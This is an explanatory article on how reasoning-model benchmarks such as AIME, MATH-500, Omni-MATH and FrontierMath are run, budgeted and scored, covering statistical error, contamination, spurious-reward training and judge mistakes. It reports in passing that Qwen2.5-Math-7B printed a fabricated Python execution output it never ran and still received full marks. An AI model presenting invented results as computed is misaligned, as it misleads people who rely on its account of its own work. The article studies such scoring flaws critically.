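# Evaluating large reasoning models on mathematics, code and science: what the benchmarks measure and how to read results at different thinking budgets

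## How reasoning models are run, budgeted and scored

A large reasoning model is a language model that generates extended reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the design popular in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe. By mid-2026, most new language models were reasoning models, as Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. Developers and outside testers measure these models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions in competition mathematics, programming or graduate-level science, with answers that a program or an expert can check.

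Scores are hard to interpret because accuracy varies with how much reasoning a model does. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 186 competition problems at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At each setting, the model made 80 attempts per problem and a second model chose which answer to submit. With the same weights throughout, gpt-oss-20b scored 58% at low, 76% at medium and 82% at high.

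### Between question and answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on the question and on everything generated so far, so writing out the working helps because each intermediate result becomes input to the next step. In most reasoning models, one marker opens the working, another closes it, and the final answer follows. Raschka points out that the markers only let software separate the working from the answer and hide the working, and that a model trained without them would probably do about as well. OpenAI hides the working from its customers but bills them for it, and says it runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request.

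Models learn to write this working largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer gives a base model, which has not yet had this training, problems whose answers a program can check. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Although DeepSeek did not grade R1's working, rewarding final answers was enough for the model to learn to backtrack and correct itself. Mathematics benchmarks with short answers also grade only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound argument.

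Test-time compute is all the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A thinking budget is the amount of test-time compute that a model may use, or that a user asks it to use, on one question.

### Four ways to set the budget

The bluntest control is a token limit, which caps how many tokens the model can generate. In OpenAI's API, the limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, and a run that reaches it has the status "incomplete", sometimes before any visible text appears. Benchmarks usually count a truncated run as wrong, even if the model was close to the answer. OpenAI suggests that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

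An effort setting is gentler. The user picks a level such as low, medium or high, and the model tends to write less or more without any fixed length. This only works because of training. The developer attaches an effort label to each training problem and makes length expensive to a degree that depends on the label. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling like this, with effort as a number between 0 and 1. The lab has not published its formula, but on Raschka's reading it amounts to something like

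reward = correctness − λ(e) × tokens generated

where e is the requested effort and λ(e) is a price per token, high when e is low. Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3 was harsher. On simple checkable tasks, a response that overran its token budget earned −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of the model, one for each of three effort levels in three domains, and then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

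Developers can also teach a model effort levels with example responses. NVIDIA introduced the medium-effort mode of Nemotron 3 Ultra with sample responses from a larger gpt-oss model running at medium effort, then refined it with reinforcement learning. *SABER*, an academic training method, sorts training problems into budget tiers by how many thinking tokens the base model spends on each, then rewards the model for keeping to each problem's tier. The effort setting often reaches the model as text. In gpt-oss it is a line in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude's effort value as part of the prompt too.

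So an effort label does not specify a fixed amount of thinking. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise treats thinking levels as relative guidelines. Both the default level and the amount of thinking at each level can change between releases. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a tester who leaves the setting alone on both compares them at different levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same level names as Sonnet 5, but a given level produces a different amount of thinking.

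Software between the tester and the model can also affect what an effort label means. For models that need a number instead of a label, the routing service OpenRouter converts the label into a thinking-token budget, according to the documentation of Inspect, a testing program from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenRouter multiplies the token limit by 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, subject to a minimum and a maximum. "High" therefore means 80,000 thinking tokens under a limit of 100,000 and 25,600 under a limit of 32,000.

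Budget forcing controls how long a model thinks by intervening during the run. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to an existing 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked problems. To shorten the thinking, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker, which made the model give its best answer so far. Unlike hitting a token limit, this still lets the model answer. To prolong the thinking, they blocked the marker whenever the model tried to produce it and appended the word "Wait". In one of their examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop, but after the inserted "Wait" it rereads the word and finds three. Some later models are trained to handle an abrupt stop. NVIDIA, for example, trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on thinking that was cut off at random points and followed by the original answer.

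The remaining method runs more attempts without changing the length of each one. The tester runs the model on the same question many times in parallel, then submits the most frequent answer or has another program choose one. The budget is the number of attempts plus any compute used to choose the answer.

Hariri and colleagues classify all such methods by treating possible responses as paths through a tree, in which each possible next token is a branch and each finished response is a leaf. Token limits, effort settings and budget forcing all act on a single path, which is called single-trajectory sequential scaling. It is simple to run, but a model that misreads the question early on has to notice its own mistake, because there are no other attempts. Parallel attempts are leaf-level scaling, in which the model finishes many responses independently and they are brought together only at the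 end. In the third regime, prefix-level scaling, a program scores unfinished responses, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This can save a great deal of computation, but if the program drops every path that would have led to a correct answer, more computation later cannot recover one.

Real systems mix the regimes, and commercial providers don't always disclose how. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode, independent of the effort setting, that performs "more model work", and it bills for all of that work. A medium-effort score in pro mode therefore has little in common with a medium-effort score in standard mode, despite the shared label.

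### The budget curve

All of this fits into one function. For a given model and a given way of spending computation, let G(B) be the expected score at budget B:

G(B) = E[ U(x, answer to x at budget B) ]

Here x is a question of the kind the benchmark represents, U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the expectation E averages over questions and over the randomness of the model's output. Hariri and colleagues, who proposed this definition, call it the test-time scaling curve, and "budget curve" is a plainer name for it.

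A published score is an estimate of one point on one such curve, and the three gpt-oss results above are three such points. Quoting any one of them as "the score of gpt-oss-20b" omits the budget at which it was measured. Similarly, comparing two models at one budget doesn't establish how they compare at others. Raschka shows that the curves for the three sizes of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI family from the summer of 2026, overlap when plotted against price, so a smaller model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort.

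Accuracy can also fall as the number of responses grows. Hariri and colleagues took 80 responses per question from one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 120 competition problems and submitted the response whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. Accuracy fell from 75.6% with one response to choose from to 65.8% with 80. The extra responses contained more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that this poor selection rule could pick.

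The unit of B also matters, because two runs with equal budgets in tokens, attempts, seconds or dollars may have unequal budgets in another of these units. Eighty short attempts can use fewer tokens than ten long ones, and a scheme that compares every response with every other makes a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of responses.

### One attempt, a vote, or any of k

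The simplest score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the questions. Testers often run each question several times and average the results to get a steadier estimate of pass@1.

A plurality vote samples several answers and submits the most frequent one. Many papers call this a majority vote, but the winning answer often gets less than half the votes. Voting amplifies the model's most common answer, whether right or wrong. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, a vote over 80 attempts will almost certainly be right. But if it gets a question right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the vote will almost certainly be wrong, and more attempts make an error even more likely. With enough attempts, the score under voting settles at the share of questions on which the model's most frequent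 answer is correct.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex and the programming benchmark HumanEval. Run each question n times, with n at least k, and count the correct attempts c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

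where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all come from the n−c failures. One minus that is the chance of at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over questions.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 64 attempts. Pass@1 is 4/64, or 6%. The chance that 16 attempts drawn from the 64 include none of the four correct ones is C(60, 16)/C(64, 16), or 0.31, so pass@16 is 69%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 4/64 and k = 16, gives 64%. Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased. Because it is a curved function of p, errors in the estimate of p do not cancel out, and its results are too low on average.

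The same 64 attempts can therefore be scored as 6% or 69%. The higher score reflects performance a person could use only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters on HumanEval. Codex-S, a further trained version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When they chose one attempt by the model's average token probability, without running the tests, the score was 44.5%. The 77.5% result relies on the same tests to pick the correct attempt and to grade it, so Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as selection by an oracle that knows the tests in advance.

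Newer models show a similar gap. The Qwen model in Hariri and colleagues' experiment had a pass@1 of 75.6% and a pass@80 of 91.7%, but a plurality vote over the 80 responses reached only 78.3%. It answered 43.3% of the questions correctly in all 80 attempts. That last figure matters to anyone who needs a dependable answer, but announcements rarely include it. Hariri and colleagues treat pass@k as a diagnostic of the pool of attempts and base claims about capability only on G(B), the score of the answer that the system submits. Other researchers use pass@k to study what training added to a base model, which is a separate question.

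### How much of a score is chance

Any benchmark is a small selection from the questions its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the score would move if the draw had come out differently. For questions marked right or wrong, with one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical size of that movement) is

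SE = sqrt( p(1−p) / n )

where p is the score and n now stands for the number of questions. At a score of 80%:

| Questions | Benchmark of that size | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 7.3 points | 66% to 94% |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 500 | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 1.8 points | 76% to 84% |

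The standard error formula fails near the top of the scale, where many leading models now score. It gives a model with 30 correct answers out of 30 a standard error of zero, yet a model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 30 right about one time in seventeen. Saturation, when leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, therefore hides real differences between models and leaves no room for new ones to show.

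Rerunning a benchmark measures only part of the error in a model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Reruns show only prediction noise, but testers sometimes run a benchmark ten times and report the small spread in the average as the whole error. If two models each repeated their own answers exactly on every run, and one got 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other got 52, reruns would show no variation. The second model would still not be reliably better, because another hundred questions could easily reverse the order.

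Miller considers the case where question difficulty is spread evenly, so that the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The variance per question is then 1/12 from the choice of questions plus 1/6 from the model's randomness. Averaging four attempts at each question halves the total variance, but even unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds of it, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. On a 30-question test, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per question, and more attempts can't bring it below 5.3.

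A worse mistake is to count every attempt as a separate question. Thirty questions with 64 attempts each give 1,920 answers, and using 1,920 in the formula produces a standard error of 1.1 points. This is nearly five times too small, because repeated attempts at one question provide little information about performance on the others. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, most scores appear without error bars, although two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

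Wang allows an exception when the particular questions matter in themselves, as with famous open problems. Data noise is then irrelevant because nobody is generalising to other questions.

Comparing two models is easier than this makes it sound, provided both answered the same questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard. An unlucky draw drags both scores down together, and the difference between them moves much less than either score. The paired standard error takes account of this:

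SE(A−B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. On 198 questions with both models near 80%, ignoring the correlation gives an error of 4.0 points on the difference, so a gap has to reach about 8 points to clear the usual 5% threshold for significance. With r at 0.5 the error is 2.8 points and the threshold falls to between 5 and 6. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of a difference is, on many benchmarks, about the same as the ordinary error of a single score. That is a handy rule for anyone who has only two published averages and no question-level results.

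Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. It cancels the shared difficulty of the questions, and most of what remains is usually prediction noise, which averaging over runs removes. For a model scoring 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

In *s1* (Muennighoff et al.), budget forcing raised the model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. If only those two answers changed, both changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time. These two scores are therefore not enough on their own to show that budget forcing helps, but *s1* also reports that accuracy rose over a series of budgets and on three benchmarks.

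### What can push a score up

Suppose a company's new model scores six points higher than its old one on a familiar benchmark, and the gap holds up in the paired comparison. The difference is real, but it could have any of several causes.

The new model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. Public benchmarks spread quickly through the web pages and code repositories that developers train on. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand in 2021 for this reason, after finding more than ten public repositories with solutions to Codeforces programming contests. Contamination raises scores on old questions but not on new ones, so the natural way to check for it is to test the model on new or secret questions.

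A new model may also score higher because it used more test-time compute, through longer reasoning, a higher default effort setting or several hidden attempts. The two scores were then measured at different budgets, and the old model might have gained as much from the same compute. Checking this requires comparing the two models' curves of score against budget.

A newer model's higher score may come at least partly from changes in the test. Scores can change with a corrected answer key, a different subset of questions, a higher token limit or a new harness (the prompts, tools and control program around the model during a test). Rerunning the old model under the new conditions shows how much of the gain comes from these changes.

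Model announcements usually suggest that a new model reasons better, meaning that it would answer more unseen questions correctly under the same test conditions and at the same budget. No benchmark measures this directly, so supporting the claim requires ruling out other explanations for a higher score. This can be difficult even for the developer, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tends to lengthen a model's reasoning while raising its accuracy. One training run can change both how well a model reasons and how many tokens it uses on each question, and a single score cannot separate the two effects.

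## Competition mathematics with short answers (AIME and MATH-500)

Much of the work on distinguishing these causes uses two competition mathematics tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest of 15 problems for high-school students who qualify through an earlier round. Its organisers set two papers a year, which gives testers 30 new problems annually, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. MATH-500 is a fixed set of 500 public problems from MATH, a collection of school-competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021 with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Its answers include whole numbers, fractions, roots and formulas.

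Both tests became standard largely because they are easy to mark. The scoring program in UK AISI's *AIME 2026* strips the formatting from a model's final answer and compares it with the correct number, so no expert has to read the response. A blind guess at an AIME answer succeeds one time in a thousand, and developers can use the same automatic check as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Because only the final answer is scored, nobody checks the working. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints a MATH-500 solution by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, to a question about the distance between two points. The model wrote a Python program, then "output: 10.816653826391969", then the correct answer, 3√13. This earns full marks, although the model could not run code and had generated the digits itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues,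 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got one AIME 2025 problem right through faulty reasoning, which is worth 3.3 percentage points on a 30-question test.

Some tests grade the whole argument instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* describes a benchmark of recent contests in which judges mark written proofs criterion by criterion. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*, two judge models mark each proof against a rubric from human experts, and the lower mark counts. MiniMax M3 has 36 of 42 points under that scheme. Such a score gives more information about the argument than a short-answer score does, but its reliability depends on the judges.

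### Thirty questions

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random draws used to pick each token. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviation of a 30-question score can hardly exceed 9 points, so the 15-point figure is probably a range. In the paper's main results, which use ten runs per model, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points.

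Other settings affect scores about as much. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different chips. One model scored 22.2% under one evaluation program and 17.7% under another, while a second model scored 26.6% under both. The published AIME 2024 scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected were based on 1 to 64 attempts per question, with token limits from 3,000 to 32,768.

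They then retested models whose developers had claimed gains from reinforcement learning, using the same set-up for each and averaging ten runs per AIME score. Three versions of a model called Open-RS, with reported gains of 10 to 15% on several contests, all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's outputs. In the retest, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, built on the same starting model, did improve, to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

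MATH-500 is much steadier, with standard deviations usually below 2 points. Its weakness is that the problems have been on the web for years.

### Questions the models had seen

Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the problems by giving each model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether its continuation matched the missing text exactly. Mathematical skill is little help on this test, because a good mathematician usually can't tell how an unfinished question will end.

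| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. In one case, Wu and colleagues gave the general-purpose version, Qwen2.5-7B, only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and reached the correct answer, 7. Llama generated a different question about divisors. The zeros for AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench are what one would expect if the model had learned the older problems from its training data, since both sets were released after the model.

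This helps explain why some models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with further reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024 against the original's 20.7%, but 7.8% against 8.7% on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero, another version, gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, and the partial-prompt results make memorization another possible explanation. In either case, LIMR's 10-point gain isn't a gain in reasoning, because it disappeared on AIME 2025. Gains from training on a stronger model's written solutions held up better. For example, s1.1-7B beat its starting point by 7 points on AIME 2024 and by 14 on AIME 2025.

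### Training on coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* shows that reinforcement learning can raise a model's MATH-500 score even without a reward for correctness. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of mathematics problems, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding selected wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested format added 13.8. Rewarding responses at random added 21.4.

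The same training barely improved Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. The effect also depended on the year of the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do because of a clipping rule in the training method, GRPO. GRPO has the model write a group of responses to each question, then makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out, but the clipping rule stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with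 probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can stop downward pushes but never upward ones. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can stop pushes in both directions.

Shao and colleagues argue that one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning in Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and those responses were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than the others. After training on spurious rewards, over 90% contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. When they switched clipping off, the reliable gains disappeared, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, in June 2025, and named clipping as the cause in the February 2026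 revision.

Wu and colleagues think the training strengthens the model's memory. They generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They argue that if random rewards worked because of Qwen's general mathematical ability, those rewards should have worked on these problems too.

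Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more simply that the starting score was too low. They compared seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores for the same starting models. In most of the papers, the "before" score was well below what the model could achieve with a suitable prompt and settings. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly measured original. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, about 15 points above the 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. Relative to that higher score, coin-toss rewards add 6 or 7 points and correct rewards about 14. These figures are rough because the two set-ups differ, but they suggest that most of the 21-point gain reported for coin-toss rewards came from getting the model to answer in a form the test could credit. Similarly,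 when Wu and colleagues removed the chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one.

Later work has not settled the matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too small to carry a useful signal, and report gains from random rewards on Llama and on QwQ, another Alibaba model. They argue that strong models benefit because few of their responses are wrong, so random rewards rarely reinforce a mistake. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue for memory as the explanation. They copied internal activations from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B into the original and traced the retrieval of stored answers to layers 18 to 20. By scaling particular neurons there, they could strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated questions. They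 also found that Qwen3-8B, a newer model, completes partial prompts in the same way. On the clean LiveMathBench, however, they found a small gain, on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suspect the model was learning to set out its solutions.

The best evidence against a pure memory account comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested OLMo 2 checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic. In one experiment, they trained on strings of random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and gave random rewards. Although the training included no question to remember or answer to reward, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

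Those are the best runs, and typical runs gained far less. In another experiment, two stages of OLMo 2 trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later stage rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. The earlier stage gained 0.6 points on average. So random rewards can bring out an ability that a model already has, even on clean problems, but they do it erratically. The large and repeatable gains are on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5, where memory, answer format and a habit of writing code could all contribute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards, calls the question open.

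Training with rewards assigned by coin toss has produced a 20-point rise on MATH-500, so a rise of that size in a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence of better reasoning. The same gain on a contest newer than the model would be much stronger evidence, provided the starting score was measured properly.

### When the marking is wrong

AIME answers are integers, so there is little room for dispute over marking. MATH-500 answers leave more room for dispute because a program has to recognise when two expressions are equal, and harder collections often use a second language model to mark answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects scores on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

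A mathematician on the team read all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for matching against a reference answer. The tagged problems included 115 that asked for a proof, 61 that relied on an image and 54 that asked for an estimate. For 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. One judge marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong.

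Ballon and colleagues then ran five models on the 4,181 remaining problems. Two judges marked the same answers: Omni-Judge, the small model that came with the benchmark, and GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI.

| Model | Marked by Omni-Judge | Marked by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% (1st) | 86.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% (2nd) | 84.5% (3rd) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% (3rd) | 89.9% (1st) |
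| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% (4th) | 83.0% (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% (5th) | 79.3% (5th) |

Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 6.5 points, putting it in first place, although its answers were the same. With over 4,000 questions, chance can't explain that gain. Two mathematicians checked 100 of the cases where the judges disagreed on GPT-5's answers. Fourteen had a fault in the dataset itself. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent expressions. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

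The stronger judge has a different weakness. It can mark a correct answer wrong when the answer key is wrong. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave an infinite family that includes (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini marked the answer wrong because it didn't match the key. Errors like this limit the maximum score to below 100%, and the best models reach that limit first.

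The table doesn't compare the models at equal budgets either. GPT-5 ran at medium effort and Gemini 3 Pro at high, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a budget of 25,000 thinking tokens.

### Why an easy test can't show what thinking adds

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (July 2026), Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar tried to find how much thinking each kind of test needs. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 problems each from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 and past AIME papers from 1983 to 2024. They used budget forcing to end the thinking after 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. In a further run, they set no thinking budget but capped the total output at 10,000 tokens. Their measure is the minimum sufficient budget, the smallest budget at which the model reaches 95% of its accuracy in that last run and doesn't fall below that level at any larger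 budget.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy was essentially flat from 256 tokens, the smallest thinking budget tested, but on AIME it never levelled off. With no budget set, the model finished thinking on 113 of the 200 AIME problems, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 87 it was still thinking at 10,000 tokens and got 11.5% right. The split was even sharper on AIME 2025, which the model can't have memorised: all 11 runs that finished were right and all 19 that didn't were wrong.

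The study can't show that thinking beyond 256 tokens is wasted on MATH-500. Budget forcing limited only the thinking, so the model could keep working in its visible answer. The 95% confidence interval for MATH-500's minimum budget runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the whole range tested. Oladri and colleagues also report a suspiciously low best score of 62.5%, where Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 94.1% for the same model. Oladri and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can trap the model in repetition. Such repetition may also explain some of the unfinished AIME runs. Their rules for extracting answers may have lowered the score too, since the last resort was to take the final number in the response, which fails when the answer is a formula. More thinking wouldn't fix such errors, whatever their cause, so the curve would look flat.

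A more general reason to expect flat curves on easy tests is that a benchmark's budget curve is an average over its questions. Questions that the model gets right after a few lines, or gets wrong at every budget, add nothing to the slope. If 90 questions in 100 are of the first kind and 6 are of the second, more thinking can add at most 4 points. A model at 94% on MATH-500 has few questions left on which more thinking could make a difference. The same model's curve is steeper on AIME because many AIME problems take thousands of tokens to solve, so a tight budget cuts off work that would have succeeded.

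### What AIME can still separate

AIME is also saturated for the strongest models. Vals AI, an independent tester, stopped adding new models to its *AIME* leaderboard for this reason. In the final table, from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 98.1%, and GPT-5.2 and Muse Spark are tied for second at 96.9%. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* lists 35 models, with scores from 99.2% down to 29.3% on the 2026 exam. The top score would be consistent with one wrong answer in 120, or four attempts at each of the 30 problems. Differences that small are not enough to rank the leading models. The site's top entries also leave the harness and evaluator blank, so readers can't tell how much thinking the models used.

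Smaller models' scores still differ widely. Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME 26*, a table from May 2026, lists ZAYA1-8B at 89.1%, Qwen3.5-4B at 84.5% and Gemma-4-E4B at 50.3%. The gap between the first and the last is far too large to be noise, but the first two are less than one and a half questions apart. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models near 85% on a 30-question test must be about 13 points apart to be told apart from noise with one attempt at each problem, and somewhat less if the testers averaged many attempts. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26* lists three open models between 89.1% and 90.2%, too close to rank.

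AIME can still show the effect of a tight thinking budget on a model that scores near 100% without a limit. Each new exam also lets testers check whether a model has memorized earlier problems, but only if the model finished training before the contest. A model released in the autumn of 2026, for example, may well have trained on the 2026 problems. The check also needs a second model for comparison, because the exams differ in difficulty.

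## Unpublished research mathematics (FrontierMath and First Proof)

AIME problems become public once the contest ends, so later models can train on them. FrontierMath's problems, by contrast, are nearly all private. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched the benchmark in November 2024 with original problems by professional mathematicians and reported that the models available then solved fewer than 2% of them.

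### How a FrontierMath run works

The first version of FrontierMath had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Twelve problems are public as samples, and Epoch normally reports scores on the rest.

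As on AIME, a program marks only the final answer. The model submits a Python function, answer(), which takes no input and has 30 seconds to return the result. The result is often an integer but can be a symbolic expression or another mathematical object, so authors can set problems whose answers would not fit into AIME's three digits.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the rest of the procedure. The model can reason at length and run Python code, in calls of up to 30 seconds each. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message. As with budget forcing, a model that reaches this limit can still give its best answer. The run ends at 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that hasn't submitted an answer by then gets zero. Both limits count the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes, so they don't translate directly into thinking tokens.

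In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, and it reran only some recent strong models. FrontierMath scores from before and after that date can therefore come from very different budgets.

Technical failures can also noticeably change scores on a set as small as Tier 4. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, 3 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems kept failing because of errors connecting to Google's service, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model solved nine problems, or 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had also solved those three.

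### Two scores for o3

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, at a time when most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result of about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch on 290, so the standard error of the difference is less than 4 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (harness) or more test-time compute, or that the older set of 180 problems might have been easier.

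The third explanation is not enough by itself. The released o3 solved 10% of 290 problems, or 29. Even if the older 180 problems were all part of the full 300 and included all 29 that it solved, and even if it would also have solved all ten public samples, it would have scored only 22% on the older set.

More compute is a likelier cause of OpenAI's higher score. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that o3 had passed 25% with "aggressive" test-time compute, according to Dataconomy (2025). The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana noted. OpenAI had in effect published scores at two compute budgets, and headlines used the higher one.

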